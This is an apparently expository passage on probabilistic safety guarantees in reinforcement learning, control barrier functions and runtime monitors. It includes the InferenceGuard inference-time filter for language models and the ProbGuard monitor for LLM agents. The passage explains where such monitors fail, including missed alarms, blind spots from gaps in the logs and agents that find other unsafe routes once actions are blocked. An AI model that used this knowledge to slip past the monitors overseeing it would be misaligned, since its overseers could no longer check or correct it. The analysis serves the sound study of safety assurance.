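When the constraint is to stay out of certain bad states, an engineer can build the shield by pruning, as model checkers do. A state also counts as bad if it has no safe action left. For example, if every action on ice might end in a fall, the shield has to block the step onto the ice, even though that step is not itself a fall. An engineer who knows all the possible transitions can build the shield before training begins, so that the agent never violates the constraint, even while it is learning. But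 the shield can't make the agent achieve anything, and an agent that stands still forever may satisfy the constraint.

The agent can also learn which actions to rule out. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) gives each action in each state a starting value of 0. The value drops permanently to minus infinity if the action does damage or leads to a state where every action already has that value. Some damage has to occur for the agent to learn these values, so the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

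An infinite penalty needs care when the unsafe event has probability zero, because the average then contains zero times infinity. Castellano and colleagues use a finite penalty, take the average, and only then let the penalty grow without limit, so an event of probability zero adds nothing to the average. In a finite MDP, this convention leaves out only transitions that can't happen, but with continuous quantities it can also leave out failures that are possible.

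Listing states and pruning them is impractical for robots with many joints. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) instead trains a filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it classifies as acceptable. The filter learns in a simulator learned from data, and it also steers the robot away from situations where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. On two simulated tasks, walking and balancing a pole on a cart, this reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods.

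Eisele and colleagues use a weaker definition of safety than a classical shield's. A state is acceptable if some policy can avoid failure for a limited number of steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. They make no claim about infinite runs, because they allow random disturbances of any size. A "safety filter" may therefore offer anything from a guarantee that holds on every run to a chance constraint over a limited time.

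### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, extend the remaining budget to problems with continuous states and actions, where a table of $k_*$ is impossible. ("Sauté" stands for "safety augmented".) They describe the task by a cost to minimise instead of a reward, and add the remaining safety budget $z_t$ to the state. If later safety costs count as much as earlier ones, $z_t$ is the original budget minus the safety cost so far. They then change the task cost to

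$$\tilde c=\begin{cases}\text{the ordinary task cost} & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ +\infty & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

The new problem has no separate constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies to it. They prove that if an optimal policy for the new problem has a finite expected cost, it almost surely stays within the budget. If the runs that broke the budget had positive probability, they would make the expected cost infinite. But a set of runs with probability zero adds nothing to the expected cost, so this argument cannot show that the budget holds on every run.

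A computer can't train on infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number $n$. They prove that the optimal expected cost approaches that of the original problem as $n$ grows. For any fixed $n$, however, a policy that risks breaking the budget may still have the lowest expected cost. Suppose a shortcut saves 10 units of task cost but breaks the budget with probability $p$, and the penalties after a violation add up to 20,000. The shortcut then lowers the expected cost whenever $p$ is below one in 2,000. In a finite MDP with finitely many budget levels, a large enough $n$ removes this problem, because only finitely many policies matter and their positive violation probabilities therefore have a minimum. With continuous states there may be no such minimum, and then a large enough finite $n$ may not exist.

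The experiments compare this method with Lagrangian training and with constrained policy optimization, another method that limits the average cost. Sootla and colleagues trained each agent five times from different random starts and usually tested the resulting policy on 100 runs. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, their method kept every test run within the budget with all three training algorithms they tried. The methods that limit the average cost all had runs that went over the budget. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability one, but a policy that fails once in a thousand runs would usually pass a test of 100 runs.

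On a double pendulum, the policies with a limit on average cost prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost was acceptable, but some runs went far over the budget. In Safety Gym, a harder set of tasks in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, a few runs of Sauté RL also went over the budget.

The theorem needs an infinite penalty, but training got worse when the finite penalty $n$ was very large. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, as the theory would suggest, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, since the task cost per step was only between 0 and 1.

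They also tested an agent that receives the penalty but can't see its remaining budget. On the double pendulum it became overcautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing the task badly. On the simple pendulum, hiding the budget made little difference, because all the runs began in nearly the same position and so had used about the same amount at any given time. Seeing the budget also let agents trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 work with different budgets without retraining.

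### InferenceGuard and "almost surely safe" text

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among possible continuations as the model generates text. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. A separate neural network, the *cost model*, scores how harmful the text is, and each response has a safety budget of 10. Another network scores how helpful the finished response is.

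The theorem, which closely follows the one for Sauté RL, is that an optimal policy with finite expected cost under an infinite penalty is almost surely safe. A response of limited length is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, so every response that can occur has positive probability. Almost sure safety would therefore mean that the policy can never produce a response that exceeds the budget.

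The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Some policy must already keep to the budget almost surely, since otherwise no policy has a finite expected cost.
- The system must follow an optimal policy for the problem with the infinite penalty.
- Safety costs must never be negative, so that a response can't win back budget it has spent. (Most of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so the raw scores would need some adjustment to satisfy this.)
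- For the part of the method that works on the language model's internal state instead of its text, that internal state must preserve all the costs and transition probabilities.

InferenceGuard doesn't compute an optimal policy. With the main settings, it works roughly like this:

1. The language model writes 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. A *critic*, a smaller network with about 0.7 billion parameters, estimates from the language model's internal state whether each response will finish within the budget. If the estimate is at most 0.5, the continuation receives a finite penalty. Otherwise its score depends on how helpful the critic expects it to be.
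3. If no continuation is acceptable, the system tries once more and avoids the tokens that failed. After the second round it keeps whatever it has.
4. The best quarter of the continuations go on to the next stage, and the system finally returns the best complete response.

The finite penalty affects only the ranking, so if every candidate has it, the search still returns one of them. The critic can also be wrong. It was trained on five sample responses to each training prompt, and a continuation passes even if its estimated probability of staying within the budget is only slightly above one half.

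Ji and colleagues tested the system on two older language models with 7 billion parameters each, Alpaca, which had no safety training, and Beaver, which had. The figures are the shares of responses that stayed within the budget:

| | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 29.47% | 75.89% |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.14% | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.04% | 100% |

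These are large improvements, though a response took 71 seconds with Alpaca and 39 with Beaver, instead of about one second. On Alpaca, about one response in eleven was still over the budget. Since any response that occurs has positive probability, one such response is enough to show that the system as tested is not almost surely safe. The perfect score on Beaver is consistent with almost sure safety, but also with a small chance of failure. This is hard to rule out because the language model gives every token a positive probability and might produce only unsafe candidates in both rounds.

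Drawing more samples might not help much on the hardest prompts. For comparison, Ji and colleagues had Alpaca write 500 complete responses to each prompt and chose among them with the same kind of safety penalty. Only 65.74% of the chosen responses were within the budget, which suggests that all 500 responses exceeded it for about a third of the prompts.

Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", although their proof concludes "with probability 1". A probability that only approaches one is a weaker guarantee, limit-sure at best, and they don't specify what would have to increase for it to get closer. It could be the number of rounds. If each round had at least some fixed positive chance of finding a safe response, a search that continued until it found one would succeed almost surely, and a designer who limited the number of rounds could still get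 as close to one as desired by allowing enough of them. With two rounds, the probability of success is a fixed number, and it may be low for some prompts.

A fallback would give a stronger guarantee than more rounds. The system could check each finished response and replace any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal that the cost model accepts. This would keep the response within the budget on every run, though some users would get no useful answer.

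Even then, "safe" would only mean that the cost model classifies a response as safe. The same cost model guides the search, supplies the critic's training targets and grades the final responses, so its mistakes don't show up in the measured safety rate. The search may also make these mistakes more common among the responses it selects. Suppose that for some prompt only 1% of the candidates are harmless, and that the cost model passes all of these but also 1% of the harmful ones. About half of the candidates that pass are then harmful, yet the measured safety rate is 100%. Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantees hold against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

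### What "zero constraint violation" can mean

"Zero constraint violation" may mean that cost stays within the limit on average, not on every run. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms with zero constraint violation throughout learning, but defines a policy's violation as the amount by which its *expected* cost exceeds the limit. One version of the constraint applies to the expected total cost of an episode and another to the expected cost at a single step. By this definition, the agent that goes left with probability 5/6 has zero violation of a limit of 5, even though its damage exceeds 5 in a third of its episodes.

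Their algorithm starts from a policy that it knows to be safe, such as a cautious set of driving rules, and mixes in new ones. Suppose the limit is 5, the known policy has an expected cost of 1, and a cautious estimate for the new policy is 9. At the start of each episode, the algorithm chooses the known policy with probability

$$\frac{9-5}{9-1}=\frac12$$

and otherwise follows the new one until the episode ends. The expected cost before the choice is then at most $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot9=5$, which is within the limit. But in half of the episodes, the agent follows a policy whose own expected cost may be as high as 9.

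Even this guarantee about averages holds only with high probability, because the agent has to estimate costs and transitions from experience, and an unlucky sample can make its estimates wrong. Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy the algorithm executes violates the constraint, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen in advance. If the agent has no safe policy to start from, it has to find one first, and the guarantee weakens to a fixed bound on the total violation.

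A chance constraint, which requires safety with at least a stated probability, is closer to what people usually mean by safety. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train robots under constraints of this kind, such as avoiding collisions for a whole episode. They note that limiting an expected cost is not equivalent to a chance constraint, although a suitable cost limit can imply one. Their guarantee involves two probabilities. For example, there might be a 99% probability that every policy the robot tries during training has at least a 95% chance of completing an episode without a collision. To guarantee the full 95%, the designer has to aim slightly higher, because the basic result allows a margin for estimation errors.

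High confidence in such a guarantee takes a lot of data. Suppose the designer wants 99% confidence across all 1,000 policy updates in a training run, with a sampling error of at most one percentage point. Mestres and colleagues' formula then requires about 260,000 episodes per update just to estimate the probability of a collision, and possibly many more to estimate how that probability changes with the policy. They used the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

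## Continuous noise and a probability-one safety theorem that was false

A robot that moves through continuous space has no list of states from which to build a shield, so control engineers often use a *control barrier function* $h$ instead. It measures how far each state is from danger, with a value that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller has to keep $h$ positive.

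Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain how this works without noise. In a simple version, the controller makes sure that at every moment

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -h.$$

Suppose a robot starts away from a wall and can choose its speed freely. When it is $h$ metres from the wall, it may approach at no more than $h$ metres per second, so at 10 centimetres away its limit is 10 centimetres per second. After $t$ seconds, its distance is at least $e^{-t}$ times its starting distance, so it never reaches the wall. A safety filter can enforce this rule by changing each unsafe command as little as possible.

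A car needs a more complicated $h$, because a fast car close to a wall can't slow down in time. Wang and colleagues note that no formula for $h$ works for every system. But if an engineer has a valid $h$ and there is no noise, the guarantee holds on every run.

### Adding Brownian motion

Engineers usually represent continuous noise by *Brownian motion*, the limit of the fair random walk as its steps get smaller and more frequent. Its path is continuous, and over any period of length $t$ it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt t$, regardless of what it did before. For small $t$, $\sqrt t$ is much larger than $t$, so over short enough periods the noise outweighs any steady push. In a ten-thousandth of a second, for example, the noise typically moves the system by 0.01, while a steady push of 1 unit per second moves it by only 0.0001.

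*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extended barrier functions to systems with this kind of noise. A *zero* barrier function has to satisfy the same inequality as before, but with the average rate of change of $h$. Clark's theorem was that if the controller always satisfies this inequality, a system that starts in the safe region stays there for all time with probability one.

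Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no control and the barrier function $h(x)=x$, so the safe region is $x\ge0$. The average rate of change of $x$ is 0, which is greater than $-x$ whenever $x$ is positive, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then implies that Brownian motion never becomes negative, but it does.

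Suppose it starts at 1. Once a path has touched zero, it is equally likely to be above or below zero at any later time. The probability that it has touched zero by time $t$ is therefore twice the probability that it is below zero at time $t$, which is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac1{\sqrt t}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This gives about 32% by time 1 and 92% by time 100, and the limit is 100%. (A path that touches zero almost surely goes below it immediately.) The average of $x$ is 1 the whole time. As with limits on average cost in reinforcement learning, a condition on an average left individual runs free to fail.

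Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that the theorem contradicted another published result. According to So and colleagues, five papers had used the guarantee by the time of the refutation. Clark (2025), in *Author's Reply to ‘Comment(s) on “Control barrier functions for stochastic systems”’*, agreed that the theorem was incorrect.

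### The gap in the proof

Clark picks a small positive threshold and divides time into intervals at the moments when $h$ crosses it. Clark then compares $h$ with an auxiliary process that is unlikely to fall far and moves only while $h$ is below the threshold. The proof shows by induction that $h$ stays at or above this process during every interval.

The induction covers infinitely many intervals, but these need not cover all of time. At any fixed delay after Brownian motion reaches the threshold from above, however short, it is equally likely to be on either side. So the chance that it crosses immediately is at least one half. Any event that depends only on the immediate future of Brownian motion has probability 0 or 1, so this chance must be 1. The same applies to crossing back, and to every crossing after that. All the remaining crossing times are therefore the same instant, and the intervals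 in the induction never extend past it.

The situation is like walking towards a door and covering half the remaining distance with each step. A claim could be true after every step and still be false beyond the door, because no step reaches it.

### The repaired result

Clark also stated a theorem about *reciprocal* barrier functions, which go to infinity at the edge of the safe region, as $B=1/h$ does. Its proof had the same gap, but the theorem is true for systems that start inside the region. A new proof by So and colleagues accounts for the infinitely many crossings, and Clark later published a corrected proof.

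In the simplest case, $B$ rises on average by at most $c$ per unit of time. The chance that $B$ reaches a level $K$ by time $t$ is then at most $(B_0+ct)/K$, where $B_0$ is its starting value. A similar argument shows that a fair random walk seldom reaches a great height before it stops. Reaching the edge by time $t$ would require $B$ to pass every level $K$, and the bound shrinks to zero as $K$ grows, so the probability is zero. This holds for every $t$, so the probability of ever reaching the edge is also zero.

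Noise in $h$ raises the average of $1/h$, because a small fall in $h$ increases $1/h$ by more than an equal rise reduces it. To satisfy the condition despite this, the controller has to push the system away from the edge at a rate of roughly $\sigma^2/h$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise over one unit of time. This rate grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero.

So and colleagues show that an unlimited push is not enough by itself, because it also has to grow fast enough. The following chances are for a system with $\sigma=1$ that starts at $h=1$:

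| Push at distance $h$ | Chance of ever reaching the edge |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $1$ | 14% |
| $1/\sqrt h$ | 9% |
| $0.4/h$ | 100% |
| $0.5/h$ | 0 |
| $1/h$ | 0 |

A push of $1/\sqrt h$ grows too slowly near the edge to keep the system from crossing it. A push of $0.4/h$ is stronger close to the edge, but it is so weak far away that the system keeps coming back and eventually crosses. For a push proportional to $1/h$, the smallest sufficient coefficient is $\sigma^2/2$, or 0.5 here. With that coefficient, $h$ comes arbitrarily close to zero but almost surely never reaches it, just as a particle in Brownian motion on a plane almost surely never hits a given point.

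Even the repaired guarantee does not hold on every run. Suppose the push is $1/h$ and the noise follows the curve $3\sqrt{1-t}-3$. Then $h$ equals $\sqrt{1-t}$, and the system reaches the edge at time 1. This noise path is continuous, and the noise has a positive probability of staying within any band around it, however narrow. The path is therefore possible in the same sense that 0.5 is a possible draw from the interval $[0,1]$, though both have probability zero.

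### Motors and clocks

Suppose random disturbances move a robot by about 10 centimetres in a typical second. A push of $\sigma^2/h$ is then 10 centimetres per second when the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall, 1 metre per second at 1 centimetre, and 10 metres per second at 1 millimetre. No motor can supply this push all the way to the wall. Nishimura and Hoshino point out that the only general way to avoid an unlimited push is for the noise to vanish at the edge, which real disturbances rarely do.

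If the push can't exceed a maximum $m$, the chance of hitting the wall from distance $h$ is at least $e^{-2mh/\sigma^2}$. For this robot, with a maximum of 1 metre per second and a start 5 centimetres from the wall, this minimum is about 1 in 22,000. The robot achieves it only by retreating at full speed forever. Between two walls it can't retreat forever, and it eventually hits one of them with probability one.

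These limits are one reason to accept a weaker guarantee. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, proposed a barrier function that needs much less control effort than a reciprocal one and gives an estimate of the probability of staying safe. Wang, Teter and colleagues (2025), in *Set Invariance with Probability One for Controlled Diffusion*, still look for controllers that guarantee safety with probability one under continuous noise, but acknowledge that high probability may be enough in practice.

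The theorem also assumes that the controller reacts instantly. A digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds its command in between, so the system may leave the safe region before the next update, as *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out. Suppose the robot is 1 centimetre from the wall and updates its command every 10 milliseconds. A command to move away at 1 metre per second takes it 1 centimetre farther from the wall in that time, on average. But the noise over that time has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, so the robot has about a 9% chance of touching the wall before the next update.

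### Gaussian noise at every step

One can instead describe the system in discrete time, where the controller chooses a command at each step and noise then adds a random displacement. If the displacement is Gaussian (normally distributed), no controller can keep the system in a bounded safe region forever. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that, sooner or later, a single displacement will be large enough to push the system outside the region.

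Suppose the safe region is an interval ten standard deviations wide. The best the controller can do is aim for the middle, and the system then leaves if the displacement exceeds five standard deviations in either direction. The risk is therefore at least about 6 in 10 million per step, whatever the controller does. Because the risk never falls below this level, the system almost surely fails eventually. At 100 steps per second, even a perfect controller has only a 50% chance of lasting about three hours and twenty minutes.

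This argument requires a bounded region. A robot that only has to avoid one wall could move further away at every step, and the risk at each step would then shrink fast enough to leave a positive chance of never hitting the wall.

Doubling the width of the interval to 20 standard deviations makes an enormous difference. The minimum risk falls to about $1.5\times10^{-23}$ per step, and the average time to failure under the best controller rises to some 20 trillion years. The system still fails with probability one. (The 20 trillion years should not be taken too seriously, since nobody can check that a real disturbance follows the bell curve ten standard deviations out.)

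### Bounds over a limited time

The probability of lasting forever is zero for both intervals, so it can't distinguish a controller that fails within hours from one that would last billions of years. The probability of leaving the interval within a stated number of steps can distinguish them. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) uses this measure because probability one is so hard to ensure.

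Cosner and colleagues had derived bounds of this kind from results that Harold Kushner published in the 1960s. In a simple case, $h$ is never more than $M$, and the controller keeps the average of the next value of $h$ at or above $\alpha h$, for some $\alpha$ just below 1. If $h$ starts at $h_0$, the system stays safe for $K$ steps with probability at least

$$\frac{h_0}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

With $h_0=M$ and $\alpha=0.999$, that is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The condition on the average is much like the one in Clark's false theorem, but the guarantee it does give weakens with time. *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a similar bound for several moving agents, and its bound on the risk also grows with the length of time it covers.

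In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) put a chance constraint on each step instead of a condition on the average. At every safe state, the controller must choose a command for which the next value of $h$ is at least $\alpha h$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The system then stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, $\delta$ has to be about one in 100,000.

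Checking such a small $\delta$ is difficult if the engineer doesn't know the exact distribution of the noise. One method uses only the mean and variance, and requires the mean of the next $h$ to exceed $\alpha h$ by at least $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations. That is 3 standard deviations for $\delta=0.1$, but 316 for $\delta=0.00001$. If the engineer knew that the next $h$ was normally distributed, 4.3 would be enough for the smaller $\delta$. Other methods use recorded samples of the disturbance, so their guarantees hold only with a certain confidence.

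Mestres and colleagues first simulated a four-legged robot walking along a narrow corridor. With $\delta=0.1$ and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying inside was about 12%. The robot stayed inside far more often than that in 400 simulated runs with each method, which suggests that the bounds are very conservative.

They then tested a real robot, a Unitree GO2, on a course 3 metres long and 1 metre wide, with a sideways-sloping wooden ramp covered in slippery plates. The robot consistently slid out of the safe region, both without a safety filter and with an ordinary barrier-function filter that ignored the disturbance. The new filter, which used disturbance data from 5,000 steps on the course, kept the robot inside in four of five runs. That is a clear improvement, but five runs are too few to estimate the failure rate, because the 95% confidence interval for the chance of success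 is 28% to 99.5%.

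## What a runtime monitor can guarantee

Engineers who can't prove in advance that a system is safe can still use a *runtime monitor*, a program that observes a run as it happens and raises an alarm or blocks an action. The monitor can make two kinds of error: a *missed alarm*, when it raises no alarm on a run that violates the requirement, and a *false alarm*, when it raises one on a run that would have been acceptable.

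### What a finite observation can settle

A monitor that observes every state can report each violation of a safety property at the step where it happens, because every violation has a bad prefix. The report may come too late, since an alarm raised just after an agent deletes a database doesn't restore the data. To prevent the deletion, the monitor has to check each action before the agent carries it out, as a shield does.

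A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never report a violation. For "the program eventually stops", the monitor can report success when the program stops, but for "the service always eventually answers", it can't report success or violation.

A requirement is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. The continuation might complete a bad prefix or a *good prefix*, which is one that guarantees the requirement holds whatever follows. All safety properties are monitorable. So is "eventually stops", although a monitor may wait forever if the program never stops. "Always eventually answers" is not monitorable. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a test of 97 formulas from a collection of common software specifications. For 43 of them, a monitor of this kind reaches no verdict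 on any run.

### Detecting a fault with probability one

A monitor can do better if it has a probability model of the system. Suppose a service starts up and then, by chance, enters one of two cycles that it can't leave. In the first it waits for requests and answers them, and in the second it crashes and restarts. A run of a finite Markov chain almost surely ends up in a group of states that it can't leave, and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. In the first cycle the service therefore almost surely keeps answering, and in the second it never answers. The monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the service enters the second cycle, even though the requirement has no deadline.

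Often the monitor can observe only an output that depends on the state, not the state itself. A Markov chain observed this way is a *hidden Markov chain*. In *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, Kiefer and Sistla (2016) construct a monitor that reads the output to tell a faulty chain from a healthy one.

For a simple example, suppose a faulty device sends an error message 60% of the time and a healthy one 40% of the time, independently at each step. The monitor keeps track of the ratio

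$$\frac{\text{probability of the messages so far from a healthy device}}{\text{probability of the messages so far from a faulty device}}$$

and raises an alarm when it falls to some small number $\varepsilon$. Each error multiplies the ratio by $0.4/0.6=2/3$, and each other message multiplies it by $3/2$, so only the surplus of errors over other messages matters. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the alarm goes off when the surplus reaches 18. If the device is faulty, the surplus grows by 0.2 per message on average. It reaches 18 with probability one, after 90 messages on average. A faulty device could in principle alternate between errors and other messages forever and never set off the alarm, so detection is almost sure but not sure.

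False alarms are rare because any sequence of messages that sets off the alarm is at least $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely to come from a faulty device as from a healthy one. A faulty device sets off the alarm with probability at most 1, so a healthy device does so with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound covers the whole infinite run, so the total risk of a false alarm stays at most $\varepsilon$ however long the device runs. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the average wait only from 90 messages to 175.

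Kiefer and Sistla prove that if monitors can tell a pair of chains apart as reliably as desired, the expected wait grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Monitors can't tell every pair apart this reliably. For example, if faulty and healthy devices differ only in how likely their first message is to be an error, later messages add no evidence. A polynomial-time algorithm can check whether a given pair can be told apart this reliably.

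The monitor in the example also assumes that a faulty device has been faulty from the start. If the device became faulty after 10,000 messages, ordinary messages would by then outnumber errors by about 2,000, and the monitor would need about 10,000 more messages to make up the difference. To avoid this delay, the engineer has to use a probability model that allows faults to begin partway through a run.

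### Monitoring an unknown chain

*Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues, 2020) describes monitors for systems that are finite Markov chains, where the monitor knows neither the chain's size nor its probabilities. The monitor can observe the states, so it can recognise one it has seen before, and it can reset the system at any time. If the requirement has a positive probability of holding, then with probability one the monitor resets the system only finitely many times, and the run after the last reset satisfies the requirement.

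For a safety property, the monitor can reset after each violation. For "eventually reaches the goal", it can allow one step before resetting on the first attempt, two on the second, and so on. "Always eventually answers" is harder because no finite run can show whether it holds. The *cautious* monitor resets whenever the run completes a loop that would violate the requirement if the system stayed in it forever. Almost every bad run eventually completes such a loop. Some good runs do too, but each attempt has a positive probability of being a good run that never does, so repeated attempts almost surely produce one.

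This can take a very long time. Suppose the system has to pass through 20 stages and at each one is equally likely to move on or repeat the stage. The cautious monitor resets at the first repetition, so it needs 20 moves forward in a row and makes about a million attempts on average. The *bold* monitor waits until the run has gone round the suspicious loop many times, and it becomes more patient each time it finds a new loop in the same run. If it has a lower bound on the chain's positive transition probabilities, its expected number of resets is at most

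$$\frac{1}{p\,(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a run satisfies the requirement and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of good runs that the monitor may abort. In a Bluetooth example with $p=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the bound is 10, and the bold monitor needed 6.6 resets on average. Without a lower bound on the transition probabilities, a version that becomes more patient after every reset still works.

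The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the monitor can never confirm that the last reset has happened. Resets also have to undo everything the system has done, which isn't possible if it sends emails or moves money.

Fischer's monitor gives a verdict during the run, along with a measure of confidence. It builds a Markov chain from the states and transitions it has seen so far, with probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. This is the chain most likely to have produced the observations. As soon as the run returns to an earlier state, the monitor can calculate the probability that the requirement will hold in this chain, which is always 0 or 1. A single run can't enter two different groups of states that have no exit, so the chain built from it has only one such group, and that group almost surely determines whether the requirement holds.

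The real system may have an exit that the run hasn't taken yet. Fischer compares how well the observed chain explains the run with how well any chain with such an exit could explain it. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, the observed chain is better by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of times the run has left the least-visited state in the group. With $p_{\min}=0.01$, the factor reaches 1,000 after 688 visits to every state. With $p_{\min}$ at one in a million, it takes about 6.9 million visits. If the engineer can't give any positive value for $p_{\min}$, the factor is 1 however long the monitor watches, because a chain with a sufficiently unlikely exit explains the run almost equally well.

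### Estimating the risk of a hidden state

Some monitors estimate the risk that the system is in a dangerous state now. van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, use the example of a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but can't distinguish an icy road from having left the road. If the readings are "dry, icy, icy", the car may still be on the ice, and the chance of that path is 9/40. Two other paths give the same readings but end off the road, and together they have probability 13/40. The risk that the car is off the road is therefore

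$$\frac{13/40}{9/40+13/40}=\frac{13}{22}\approx 59\%.$$

After just the readings "dry, icy", the probability is 10%. With a threshold of 25% and at most three readings, a monitor that raises an alarm after two icy readings in a row is correct. It doesn't have to calculate any probabilities while the car is moving.

Such a monitor is "correct" if it raises an alarm on exactly those sequences of readings whose risk is above the threshold. After "dry, icy, icy", the car is still on the road in 41% of cases, so many of this correct monitor's alarms are false in the ordinary sense. It also raises no alarm after "dry, icy", when one car in ten has already left the road.

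How much computation a monitor needs to estimate risk depends on the system. For a hidden Markov chain, the monitor stores one probability per state and updates it after each reading. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle drives near the runway. The aircraft's sensors report the vehicle's position imprecisely, and nobody can assign probabilities to what its driver will do, so the monitor has to assume the worst choices consistent with the readings. If it tracks every possibility, the number of distributions it stores can grow exponentially. Junges and colleagues avoid this by turning the question into a model-checking problem solvable in polynomial time.

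Checking a finished monitor against every possible sequence of readings is harder. Van der Maas and Junges prove that this problem is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. For systems with thousands of states, their tool still produced monitors that are provably correct on $10^{22}$ sequences.

### ProbGuard

Few monitors for language-model agents calculate probabilities. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) classified 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents, and found that only one, ProbGuard, had a probabilistic basis. That count is probably too low, because when they repeated their search they found ten earlier studies they had missed, including ShieldAgent, a monitor that uses probabilities to assess which rules are relevant.

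Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that learns a Markov chain from logged runs:

1. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The software counts the transitions in the logs. If the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps and turned it on at 31 of them, that transition has an estimated probability of 17%.
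3. During a new run, the software uses a PCTL query to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

They first tested the predictions on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. In seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, every prediction came before the violation:

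| Alarm if the predicted chance of staying safe is below | Average warning time in the seven scenarios | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The setting that gives the longest warning also raises an alarm on every safe run. At a setting of 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. In one of these it came 0.01 seconds before, which is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds the calculation takes.

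The second test used a household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response to a predicted violation | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta=0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, $\theta=0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, $\theta=0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour, but at least 87% of runs end without a completed task. A warning preserves most of the agent's usefulness, but about one run in seven is still unsafe. Blocking individual actions can work even less well. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

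### Transitions missing from the logs

Wang and Wei learned each chain from only 30 runs. Suppose that in one run out of a hundred, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the car goes straight from "clear road" to "collision". Thirty logged runs have a 74% chance of containing no such event. If they contain none and the software uses raw frequencies, it assigns that transition probability zero. If the learned chain has no other route to a collision, it predicts that the car will stay safe with probability exactly one, and no threshold will trigger an alarm. This prediction results from a gap in the logs, even though it looks like a model checker's proof of almost sure safety.

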